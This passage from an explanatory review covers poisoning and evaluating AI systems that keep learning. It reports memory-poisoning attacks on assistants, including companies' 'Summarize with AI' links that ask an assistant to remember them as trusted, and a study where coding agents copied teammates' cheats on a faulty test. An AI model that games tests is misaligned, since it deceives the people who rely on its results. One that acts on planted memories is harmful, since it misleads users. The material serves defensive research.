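Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The attack can therefore work on real products, but these figures don't measure how often it would, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded. That selection explains how Claude could store the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts here but only 6.5% of the action memories in the main test.

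### How a false memory lasts and spreads

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed one poisoned item through later tasks. They added it to the result of a single tool call, such as the text of an email, then let the agent do ordinary work without further interference. They tested GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five memory systems, and repeated the experiment after another language model had refined the poison for each system.

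| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Later tasks that carried out its aim | Same, after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Storing the poisoned text was often not enough for the attack to work. Graphiti stored it in 98% of runs but usually didn't retrieve it in later tasks, because it retrieves short facts about how things are related instead of the original text. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the whole poisoned text was in storage, but the facts retrieved for a later task didn't include it.

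If an agent retrieves the false invoice rule and follows it, the record of that task may also enter memory and become another copy of the poison. In the first experiment, between 18% and 40% of the retrievals that contained poison included such later copies, depending on the memory system. Refining the poison raised this to between 37% and 63%. Deleting only the original entry would therefore often leave copies behind. Several matching entries may also make a false rule look like established practice.

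Ordinary use weakens the poison mainly by giving the system other things to retrieve. In sequences of up to 60 tasks on mixed subjects, the attack became less frequent over time in four of the systems. In Letta, it continued at about 15% after more than 30 tasks, probably because Letta includes a core memory in the model's context in every session. But when the agent had a history of about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, Letta's rate fell to zero. Memora had the highest rate in that experiment, at 5.3% of later tasks, and 45% of its runs still contained at least one successful attack. A nearly empty memory is therefore easier to poison than a well-used one, though a long history is not reliable protection.

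Companies have already tried to plant memories in users' AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants found in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to promote themselves. Many websites put the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which are easy to add with free software. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

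Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants saved the recommendations or later repeated them. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its own Copilot. The findings are good evidence that ordinary marketing departments have a motive to poison memories, but they don't show how much advice has changed as a result.

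### When a passed test becomes an example

An agent's memory may also include test results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents working on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents were instructed not to work around the tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer. In team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, in which the system labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

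When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 4% of those who saw only honest work cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat that had passed the test. The agents' weights never changed, so the difference came entirely from what they had read. The faulty test passed one agent's cheat, which then served as an example for the others.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy a cheat because the word "accepted" acts as permission, or because the record shows a method that works. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. But the high remaining rate suggests that the example itself matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can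 therefore learn to cheat from code in the record even when it is marked as a failure.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the set-up. Most experiments used GPT-5.6-Luna. In a later one, 44% of agents that saw no accepted cheat still cheated, compared with 4% in the first team experiment. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate to 96%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

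Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater raised the cheating rate to 30% within a few rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or training data. The study covers only programming problems with one faulty test, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most cases.

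### Reach, inspection and deletion

The routes differ in how many people the poison reaches and in what someone has to do to find and remove it.

| Route | Reach | Inspection | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Everyone who uses the model | The operator can read the votes and test the model, but cannot read the false lesson in its weights | Restore an earlier version or retrain without the false votes |
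| One user's memory | One account | The user can read the saved notes, though a summary may omit some | Delete the note, its sources and any copies |
| Memory shared by users | Anyone whose request retrieves the poison | The operator can read the records | Delete the record and any copies |
| Record shared by a team of agents | Every agent that reads it | The operator can read the record | Delete the entry and restart conversations that have already read it |

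Restoring an earlier version removes everything the model has learned since, including anything useful. Restoring worked for GPT-4o because OpenAI had a good version from the week before and noticed the problem within days. If false votes had been entering the training data for months, the operator would first have to work out which version was clean.

Memories stored as text are easier to inspect than weights, but deleting one can take several steps. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out some of what the system can use. To remove a saved memory completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first appeared, and any file or connected app that contains the information. If a false rule about invoices came from an email, the assistant may still be able to read that email after the user deletes the memory.

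In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from the memory summary. In the newer version, according to Anthropic, notes remain until the user deletes them separately. A user who deletes only the conversation involving a suspicious web page will therefore leave in place any false note it produced. Users can read and edit each note, which makes a known falsehood easier to correct. In organisations, however, Anthropic's audit logs do not record individual members' edits to their memories, so an investigator may find it hard to establish when a note changed.

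A false statement stored in an agent's memory can also enter a model's training data. With "Improve the model for everyone" switched on, OpenAI may train on a user's chats and remembered information, so a claim planted in one account could in principle influence a model that millions of people use. OpenAI has not reported such a case, and Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that a single copy would have little effect. However, a button that planted the same recommendation in thousands of accounts could create many copies, and deleting the stored memories after training would not remove what the model had learned from them.

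## How long a test result holds for a system that keeps learning

OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o because it had reason to trust that version. Such trust usually comes from tests, but a test measures only how a system behaves when the test is run. If the system has kept learning since then, it may behave differently.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this argument with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators establish that CodeBot refuses to write malware and produces secure code by default. These findings hold until the next version if its weights are frozen, but if it learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, then six months later they are using a different model that nobody has tested.

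These changes can happen without an attacker. CodeBot might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. A model might also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns to satisfy them may gradually refuse less. Experiments on fine-tuning give this last possibility some support. In a conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) cites a finding that training on harmless, widely used data can weaken a language model's safety training.

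We can tell from the argument that a test result can expire, but not how quickly. Pang and colleagues' attack did most of its damage in a single update, so the age of a result can be a poor guide to whether it still holds. The Oxford post gives test results a "half-life", which suggests a steadier decline than that attack caused.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series on the forum LessWrong, points out that evaluators may be unable to reproduce months of an agent's accumulated memory before release. They can fill a memory with unrelated invented notes, but a believable history is much harder to invent, because each note in a real memory may depend on how the agent acted on earlier ones.

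### Three objections

Many products still change in discrete versions, as the Oxford post acknowledges. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this partly to forgetting, which makes continuous updates to a language model risky. A company that freezes and tests each version has a valid result for each one. Cursor does this even when it releases a new Composer every five hours. At that pace, only quick tests can finish before the next release. A two-week expert investigation would finish about 67 releases late.

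Evaluators can read an agent's written memories and delete false ones, but they can't tell from reading a note how often the agent will act on it. To find out, they have to give a copy of the agent the same notes and some related tasks. This is practical for one account but not for millions of accounts with different notes.

Companies can also limit how far a system moves from the version they tested. The LessWrong post calls such updates bounded and expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will suffice for agents whose updates are bounded and written as text. Limiting updates is a good approach if the limit applies to the behaviour that matters. A limit on the number of notes, for example, would not stop one harmful note.

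### Testing a copy

A system that learns from its tests will change because of them, so constant testing may not keep its results up to date. If an operator sends the same 1,000 labelled emails through a live spam filter every week, the filter learns the labels and its score rises. Withholding the labels does not always prevent a test from changing the system, because TENT adapts models to unlabelled images and an agent may save notes about a test.

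The operator can avoid this by copying the system, testing the copy and discarding whatever it learns. The copy has to include everything that stores past learning, because an agent copied without its memory is effectively a new agent.

Whether to freeze the copy depends on what the operator wants to measure. Testing a frozen copy of a spam filter shows how the current version would classify a given message. But TENT adapts to every batch before classifying it, so a frozen copy would behave differently from the system in use. The operator should instead let the copy adapt normally during the test and delete it afterwards.

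Testing a snapshot of the system can't show how the next updates will change the live version, or how users and attackers will respond to those changes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds that a robot partly chooses its own experiences, so testing its present skill reveals little about what it will learn next. The snapshot may also behave differently if it can recognise the test.

Live comparisons can fill part of this gap. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continued learning after release, gives the example of Lyft, which alternates between two policies in its live service and compares the results. This method measures how real users react, but if the system learns, one policy's effects may carry over into the other's turn. It also exposes real users to any harm a policy causes.

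Frequent snapshot tests are expensive too. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Chan suggests that some cheaper checks may still work, such as testing whether a self-driving car obeys traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. That check remains useful when the laws change, because it compares the car's behaviour in two situations rather than against an old list of correct answers. But a car that broke the law equally by day and by night would pass, so the check can't replace other tests.

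### Evaluation blocks

A research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, froze learning systems at scheduled points to test them. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the schedule for systems that controlled simulated robots, drones and cars, explored open worlds or played StarCraft. Each simulated lifetime began with an evaluation block. The system then learned one task in a learning block, and another evaluation block tested it on every task, including those it had not yet learned.

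Testing every task at each evaluation lets evaluators measure several effects of learning separately. If a drone scores 80 on one task before learning another and 60 afterwards, its backward transfer is 60/80, or 0.75. A value below 1 means the new learning interfered with the old skill. Forward transfer applies the same comparison to a task the system has not yet learned. Performance maintenance tracks a task over a longer period and falls below zero if the system forgets.

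Of 18 configurations, 13 met the threshold for forward transfer, but only three met the threshold for performance maintenance. The second count makes forgetting look more common than it was, because a system had to score significantly above zero on maintenance to pass, and one that kept its skills exactly as they were would have failed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their standard can be too harsh.

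The schedule also affected forgetting. The driving system showed no clear forgetting when it learned each task in a single long block, but significant forgetting when it returned to the tasks in shorter blocks and changing order.

The programme also tried to measure whether a system recovered faster over its lifetime, by counting how much experience it needed to regain its earlier performance after each drop. The measure failed because some systems never recovered, and the scores of others varied so much that researchers could not tell when they had recovered. Recovery time after an attack may be just as hard to measure in a system with noisy scores.

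Evaluation blocks also don't measure what happens between them. A skill can collapse and return within one learning block, and an attacker who knows the schedule can wait until a test has finished before poisoning the data. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) reduces the first problem for a StarCraft agent by also using its learning curves, which record performance during the learning blocks.

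### How a hidden test set wears out

Operators who test every update usually do so to decide which ones to keep. They can test each one on hidden examples that the system never trains on, but the hidden set becomes less reliable each time its results influence a decision.

Suppose an operator has 100 candidate updates, each truly 80% accurate, and tests them on the same 1,000 hidden items. Chance typically moves each score by

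√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 percentage points

Suppose an operator tests 100 updates, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and picks the one with the highest score. If the standard error of each score is about 1.3 percentage points and the updates make independent errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. The chosen update will therefore appear to be about 83% accurate, although it would average 80% on fresh items. If the operator had required a score of 82%, each update would have had about a 6% chance of passing, but at least one of the hundred would almost certainly have passed.

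The problem can be worse when earlier results influence later choices. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Each example had 10,000 measurements. They kept the measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked strongest in the training set. The classifier scored over 63% on the hidden set. They had not trained it on the hidden examples in the usual sense, but they had used those examples to choose its measurements.

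Real updates usually make similar errors, which slows this wear. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images. Independent errors would have given 62%. For *n* hidden items and agreement *s*, the expected exaggeration for the best of 100 equally accurate updates is about

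2.5 × √((1 − *s*) / 2*n*)

The table applies this to the 1,000-item example. It also shows how often one update would score two points higher than an equally good current version.

| Agreement between versions | Apparent accuracy of the best of 100 | Chance that one update wins by two points |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (independent errors) | 83.2% | About 13% |
| 85% | 82.2% | About 5% |
| 98% | 80.8% | Below 0.01% |

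Successive small updates to one system may well agree on 98% of items, so the 83% figure is close to a worst case for choosing among a fixed set of equally good updates. The figure does not cover cases where a developer uses earlier scores to design later updates.

The last column shows the value of requiring a margin. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a margin to protect the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. Its method publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set amount. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so competitors learn little from small chance differences.

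A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin faced a deliberate attack in one test. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With ordinary scoring, the combined answers appeared increasingly accurate on the 4,000 public items but stayed at chance on 8,000 others. With the Ladder, the false improvement was small. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the original ones. However, competitors had hardly overfitted the public set, so the attack is better evidence for the method's value than the competition is.

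Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden set. If the two scores are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise, it reports the hidden-set score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. Even with the smallest possible budget, its theorem requires about 5.5 million hidden examples for 100 checks accurate to within five points at 95% confidence. The experiment's looser settings worked but did not meet the conditions of the proof.

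Medical software rarely has test sets of that size. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration, therefore proposes revealing only whether an update passed. Even that result can influence which update is proposed next, so ten successive decisions allow for 1,023 possible tests. Dividing a 5% allowed risk of error equally among them would leave each with about 0.005%, and few useful updates could pass such a strict test. The paper's method instead transfers an approved update's share of the allowed risk to later tests and takes account of similarities between updates. In the paper's experiments, this approved substantially more good updates while still controlling the risk of approving a bad one.

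These methods protect against reuse of a test set but not against drift in the data. A hidden set of email from 2003 would be a poor test of a current spam filter even if nobody had ever used it. New mail supplies fresh test items, as long as the operator can trust the labels.

### Drift limits and triggers for re-testing

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) proposes a regular cycle for approving updates to medical software. The manufacturer submits a candidate, which it can't change afterwards. The approval system tests all candidates on the latest monitoring data, updates the installed version if appropriate, and collects new data. If the data change by at most *V* per period, on a suitable measure, a fixed candidate's average loss can increase by at most *V* per period.

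An operator can estimate how long a test result remains useful by calculating how far accuracy could have fallen since the test. Suppose a snapshot of the system was 92% accurate when tested, and drift can reduce its accuracy by at most half a point a week. After four weeks, the snapshot should still be at least 90% accurate. If the live version disagrees with the snapshot on 3% of current messages, its accuracy can be at most three points lower, or at least 87%, ignoring sampling error. Measuring the disagreement requires no correct labels, so the operator could track this lower limit and order a new test whenever it falls below, say, 88%.

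The calculation depends on *V*, which the operator has to assume. It also applies only to average accuracy, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger has not yet arrived.

Measuring changes in weights would not necessarily be better than comparing outputs, because a small change can reverse every answer, as in Margiotta and colleagues' example. But outputs are harder to compare for language models, because two differently worded answers may be equally safe. Operators of these models would have to choose specific behaviours to compare, such as whether the model refuses a request.

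In a post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes automatically re-testing language models when they drift past a set limit, logging what each update taught the model, and stating in reports how long the findings should hold. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, which might reveal damage before behaviour changes. It describes these ideas as undeveloped and notes that current methods for studying such mechanisms assume a fixed model.

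Researchers have already used some of these controls in simpler systems. For example, Zhu and colleagues compared a system with an older copy, and Press and colleagues reset theirs regularly. Neither experiment shows what limit would keep a general-purpose assistant safe.

### Testing possible histories

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, argues that evaluators should study the paths a system might take as it learns. They propose running many copies of the system through long series of interactions before release. Some copies would receive scripted inputs, some would interact with simulated users, and others would choose their own activities. At regular intervals, evaluators would pause learning and test each copy's abilities and tendencies.

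A monitor trained on these records would then forecast a deployed system's later scores from its current state and likely future interactions, and estimate the uncertainty of each forecast. If the forecasts became unreliable or indicated harmful behaviour, an automatic control could pause learning or restore an earlier version of the system.

Evaluation blocks already test a system repeatedly along a planned path. This proposal would test it along many paths and use the results to predict its behaviour on new ones, because testing every update is impractical when a general-purpose system learns separately from each user. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the order of conversations, the pauses between them and the memory settings. It says that simulated users can reveal patterns in a system's behaviour, but warns that their simulated trust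 or distress is not evidence of how people would feel.

Researchers have tried parts of this approach but have not yet combined long simulated histories with forecasts for deployed systems. Yang and colleagues, for example, followed poisoned memories through as many as 60 later tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context.

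Forecasting may fail if small early differences lead to very different behaviour later. This concern is realistic, since most of Vaid's coding agents cheated after seeing a single accepted cheat. A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulations never reach. Evaluators therefore can't rule out a harmful pattern, however many harmless paths they find, although finding one path to such a pattern proves that it exists.

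Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems whose learning is easier to predict. One option is to let a system accumulate experience only for as long as forecasts about it are reliable. If forecasts for an assistant were reliable for only a day, its operator would have to pause its learning and test it every day.

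## Telling poison from real change, and what defences can guarantee

Pausing a system or restoring an earlier version helps only if the operator knows that the system has learned something false, and the data alone may not show this. Suppose 10,000 customers of a shop share an email filter, and almost none of them has ever reported the shop's newsletter. Then 4,000 of their accounts start reporting it as spam. The customers may have grown tired of it, or they may still want it and a rival shop may have hijacked their accounts. In both cases, the filter could receive the same messages and labels from the same accounts in the same order.

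A filter that has only this stream to go on must block the newsletter with the same probability, *q*, in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − *q* when the customers are tired of the newsletter, and with probability *q* when a rival has hijacked the accounts. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one case the filter is wrong at least half the time. No algorithm can avoid this, and more data won't help while the attacker can keep imitating tired customers.

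The operator therefore needs information from outside the stream. If no attacker could control more than 500 accounts, most of the 4,000 reports must be genuine. Kloft and Laskov's limits on the anomaly detector depend on a similar assumption about the attacker's share of the traffic. The operator could also phone some of the customers to check their reports. Every defence relies on outside information of this kind and can fail if that information is wrong.

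### When a continual learner can recover

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan work out which attacks a family of learners can survive. The learner receives tasks in sequence, keeps no old data and, like EWC, adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their previous values. The designer chooses how to measure that movement and can make some weights much harder to move than others. The attacker knows the current model and data, and changes the inputs or labels of each poisoned task by an average squared amount of at most *M*. A defence succeeds if the model's extra loss, compared with the best single model for all the tasks, provably shrinks to zero as tasks accumulate.

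Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and shift. A frequent attack poisons a constant share of tasks, while an infrequent one poisons a fixed number. An attack is unbounded if *M* grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks, and bounded if it grows more slowly. A shifted attack pushes the data in a consistent direction, whereas the changes in an unshifted attack average out to zero.

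| Frequency | Size | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Converges with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | Unshifted | Converges, and faster with a suitable penalty |

The proof for the first row uses a model with a single weight. Each task supplies one noisy measurement of a true value, and the model moves part of the way towards it:

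new weight = *c* × old weight + (1 − *c*) × measurement

The designer may choose a different *c*, between 0 and 1, for every task. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement. After *T* tasks, the expected error is

Δ + (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₜ) × (starting error − Δ), with *t* = *T*

Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 0 and the attacker adds 2. If the product of the *c*'s shrinks to zero, the influence of the starting value disappears and the model settles at 12. If the product stays above zero, the starting value keeps some influence and the model never reaches 10, even without an attack.

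This is a numerical version of the newsletter problem. Measurements that average 12 could come from a true value of 10 with poison or a true value of 12 without it, so no learner could do better from the stream alone in this example.

In the second row, the attacker adds random noise with mean zero and variance proportional to the number of tasks, *T*. Averaging over the tasks divides the variance by *T* at best. With a variance of 100 over 100 tasks, or 10,000 over 10,000 tasks, the average still has a variance of at least 1.

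These impossibility results are narrower than they appear in the table. They cover only learners that use this kind of penalty, and they show that guarantees fail on particular problems. In both proofs the attacker poisons every task, although the definition of a frequent attack requires only a constant share. Suppose the attacker instead poisons one measurement in ten, changing it from about 10 to about a million. The average would be about 100,000, but if the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1, the median would be about 10.1. A learner that could store every measurement and take the median would therefore have only a small error under an attack that ruins an average.

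In the fourth row, the poison eventually averages out, so what matters is how fast. The attacker's best strategy is to concentrate his noise in the directions where the model is most sensitive, so Hu and Duan's defence makes the model harder to move in those directions. Their proof of a faster rate covers only the special case in which the vulnerable directions never change. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 in which the attacker could poison every task, the defence learned faster than EWC and lost less accuracy. However, the model also learns genuine changes in the protected directions more slowly.

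### Finding the bad update

When attacks are infrequent, the learner could reject any task that moves its weights unusually far. But a large move can come from a poisoned task that damages a good model or from a clean task that repairs a damaged one, and rejecting the clean task would leave the damage in place.

Task-to-task verification removes the influence of the older model from the comparison. In the one-weight example with a constant *c*, the score is the size of

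latest change in the weight − *c* × previous change

Under the update rule, the score equals (1 − *c*) × (latest measurement − previous measurement), so it doesn't depend on the starting weight. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the true value is 10. If earlier poison has left the model at 20, two clean tasks move it to 15 and then to 12.5. The changes are −5 and −2.5, and the score is 0. If a healthy model at 10 receives one clean task and then a poisoned measurement of 20, the changes are 0 and 5, and the score is 5.

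A high score means that the latest two tasks conflict, but doesn't show which one is bad, so the system discards both and restores the model from before them. For larger models, Hu and Duan do the same cancellation with matrices, which requires storing recent weights and estimates of the loss's curvature around them.

For linear regression, they prove that the error after *K* attacks in *T* tasks is at most on the order of *K*²/(ε*T*), where ε is the allowed chance that clean data ever cause a false alarm. With ten attacks in 100 tasks and ε = 0.05, the bound is 20 before constant factors, which is a very weak guarantee. With ten attacks in 100,000 tasks and the same ε, it is 0.02.

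Hu and Duan divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 images each and poisoned ten tasks. The method detected every attack on both data sets, while test accuracy on CIFAR-100 looked deceptively stable. With the defence, CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. The attack on CIFAR-100 was crude, adding 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned task. Under these infrequent attacks, iCaRL, a replay method whose stored images were clean, did better than undefended EWC, but it did much worse than EWC when the attacker could poison every task.

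These experiments contain no real drift, because the tasks are random portions of one shuffled data set. The proof likewise assumes that all tasks share one true answer. The results are good evidence that the method can distinguish large, rare attacks from ordinary variation, but the experiments did not test whether it can distinguish an attack from real drift.

The published algorithm suggests what would happen if it did. Suppose the measurements change permanently from 10 to 20. The first measurement of 20 causes an alarm, and the system discards two tasks. It then has no stored pair to check the next task against, so it learns from that task, and the following task agrees with it. The system therefore treats a brief change as an attack and a lasting one as real. This rule is sensible if attackers soon give up, but an attacker who keeps going will succeed after a short delay.

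### Trusted test data

An operator who has some mail known to be correctly labelled can test each new message before the filter learns from it. Nelson and colleagues proposed this method for SpamBayes and called it Reject On Negative Impact. The operator trains the filter with and without the message, then compares the two versions on labelled mail. If the message makes the results much worse, the operator excludes it from training.

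The test needs a small training set, because one message barely affects a filter trained on a large set. Suppose a word appears in 2 of 10 ham messages and in none of 10 spam messages. Adding one dictionary email, labelled as spam, raises the word's raw score from 0 to 0.31. If the word appears in 50 of 5,000 ham messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, the same email raises the score only to 0.02. In the small set, the email raises the scores of thousands of ordinary words in a similar way, and the filter starts to misclassify the trusted ham.

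The targeted attack on a rival's bid is harder to catch, because the trusted mail may not contain the words the attack uses, so the results may hardly change. On the SpamBayes mailing list, one reader suggested adding the scheme to deal with the "less targeted form" of the attack. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that people training a filter by hand already did something similar by intuition. An accumulative attack could also pass, since its early batches are designed to leave accuracy almost unchanged.

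The test can slow adaptation badly. If the trusted mail includes last year's newsletters, labelled as ham, the filter will reject honest reports from customers who now consider them spam. The operator has to relabel the trusted mail as opinions change and replace it as repeated use makes it less reliable.

Nelson and colleagues' second defence sets the boundaries between ham, unsure and spam from the data instead of fixing them in advance. A dictionary attack raises the scores of nearly all mail, but if ham still scores lower than spam, moving the boundaries restores most of the correct verdicts. The defence gives little protection to a single targeted email whose score has risen above the rest.

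### A few verified labels

In the newsletter example, phoning a sample of customers settles the question. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many such checks a bandit learner needs. The attacker resembles the one in Jun and colleagues' work, but keeps every reward between 0 and 1 and reports zero whenever the learner picks any option other than the target.

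This attacker, too, needs only about log *T* false rewards in *T* rounds against any algorithm that has low regret on clean data. Substantially fewer would not be enough against UCB. Rangi and colleagues prove that, once *T* is large enough, UCB tries every option at least log(*T*/2) times, whatever rewards it receives. In a million rounds that is about 13 tries per option, and the attacker has to corrupt enough of them to keep the best option looking bad.

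Their simplest defence is to verify every reward while the learner compares the options, then commit to the winner and ignore all later feedback. For each inferior option, the comparison takes about

log *T* / Δ²

verified rewards, where Δ is how much worse the option is than the best. If Δ is 0.1, that is about 1,400 checks in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The learner then has the same order of regret as it would without an attack, even if the attacker corrupts every unverified reward. A second version mixes verified exploration into UCB. Rangi and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs checks on the order of log *T* to recover fully.

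The guarantee changes if the operator can afford only a fixed number of checks, *N*. With *K* options and an unlimited attacker, some problems then force a regret of at least a constant times

*T* × √(*K*/*N*)

With ten options and 1,000 checks, this is a tenth of *T*. The hard cases are those where the options differ by too little for 100 checks of each to detect. If the attacker's total corruption *C* is also limited and he must act before seeing each choice, another of their algorithms keeps regret to about the smaller of *C* and *T*/√*N*, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on *K*.

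All these results assume that the true rewards never change. A learner that has committed to one restaurant and ignores its reviews can't be poisoned, but it also can't detect a real change, such as the chef leaving. If the best restaurant changed 100 times in a million rounds, the app would need a new comparison each time. With two restaurants and a Δ of 0.1, that would take about 92,000 checks, compared with 1,400 for a single comparison, and the app would also need a way to determine when to start each one. The defence also fails if an attacker can corrupt the verification, for example by bribing the people the operator phones.

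### Permission to abstain

Some systems can decline to answer, as when a filter puts a message in an "unsure" folder. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream in which the genuine inputs come from one fixed source and an attacker can insert any number of others. Every label is correct. The learner is penalized for each wrong answer and for each abstention on a genuine input, but not for abstaining on an inserted one.

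Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 1, and everything above an unknown cutoff is spam. The filter has seen a legitimate message at 0.3 and spam at 0.6, so the cutoff could be anywhere between them. It classifies messages that score outside that gap and abstains on those inside it. An attacker could keep sending messages that score in the gap, each chosen to fool a filter that had to guess. The abstaining filter makes no mistakes, and it narrows the gap each time it learns the label of one of these messages.

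Genuine messages rarely fall in the gap. A new one does so only if it lies closer to the cutoff than every earlier genuine message on its side. Because genuine messages arrive in random order, the chance of this after *n* genuine messages is at most about 2/*n*. Goel and colleagues prove that the expected number of abstentions on genuine messages is at most 2 log *T* over *T* messages, or about 28 when *T* is a million.

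More complex rules require a learner that abstains less readily, because some doubt may remain about almost every input. Goel and colleagues' general method measures how much uncertainty each possible label would leave. If both labels would leave a lot, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so that a mistake rules out many possible rules. The guarantee depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. If the source of the genuine inputs is known, the method makes at most about *d*² log *T* mistakes and 6*d* unnecessary abstentions on average.

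*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to the order of *d* log *T* mistakes and at most two unnecessary abstentions. For *d* = 10 and a million inputs, the bound on mistakes falls from about 1,400 to 480. The bounds are much higher when the learner doesn't know the source. If the attacker fixes his inputs in advance, the learner can then limit mistakes to about *T*^α and unnecessary abstentions to about *d* × *T*^(1−α), for any α from 0 up to 1. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, no learner can do better on every problem. Setting the two limits equal gives about 3,200 of each in the same example.

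A single false label can defeat this defence. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.5, and the attacker gets a spam message at 0.8 labelled as ham. The learner then treats everything below 0.8 as certainly ham and lets through all the spam between 0.5 and 0.8. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, extends the method for simple cutoffs to labels that flip at random, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. The thesis also corrects part of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown sources.

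A genuine change in the cutoff would have the same effect as a false label, because the learner never reconsiders a possibility it has ruled out. Abstaining on inserted inputs may also have drawbacks in practice. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next, and abstaining just means waiting as an ordinary processor would. But if a mail provider's staff read every "unsure" message, they could have thousands of extra messages to read each day.

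### Delay, quarantine and rollback

Waiting gives the operator time to collect outside information. If the filter holds the 4,000 newsletter reports for a day before learning from them, as Kloft and Laskov suggested for their anomaly detector, the provider may discover that someone has hijacked the accounts. But the filter also learns a day late when the change is real. If a new kind of spam arrives at 50 messages an hour, the filter lets through 1,200 of them in that day. An attacker can still succeed if nothing exposes him during the delay.

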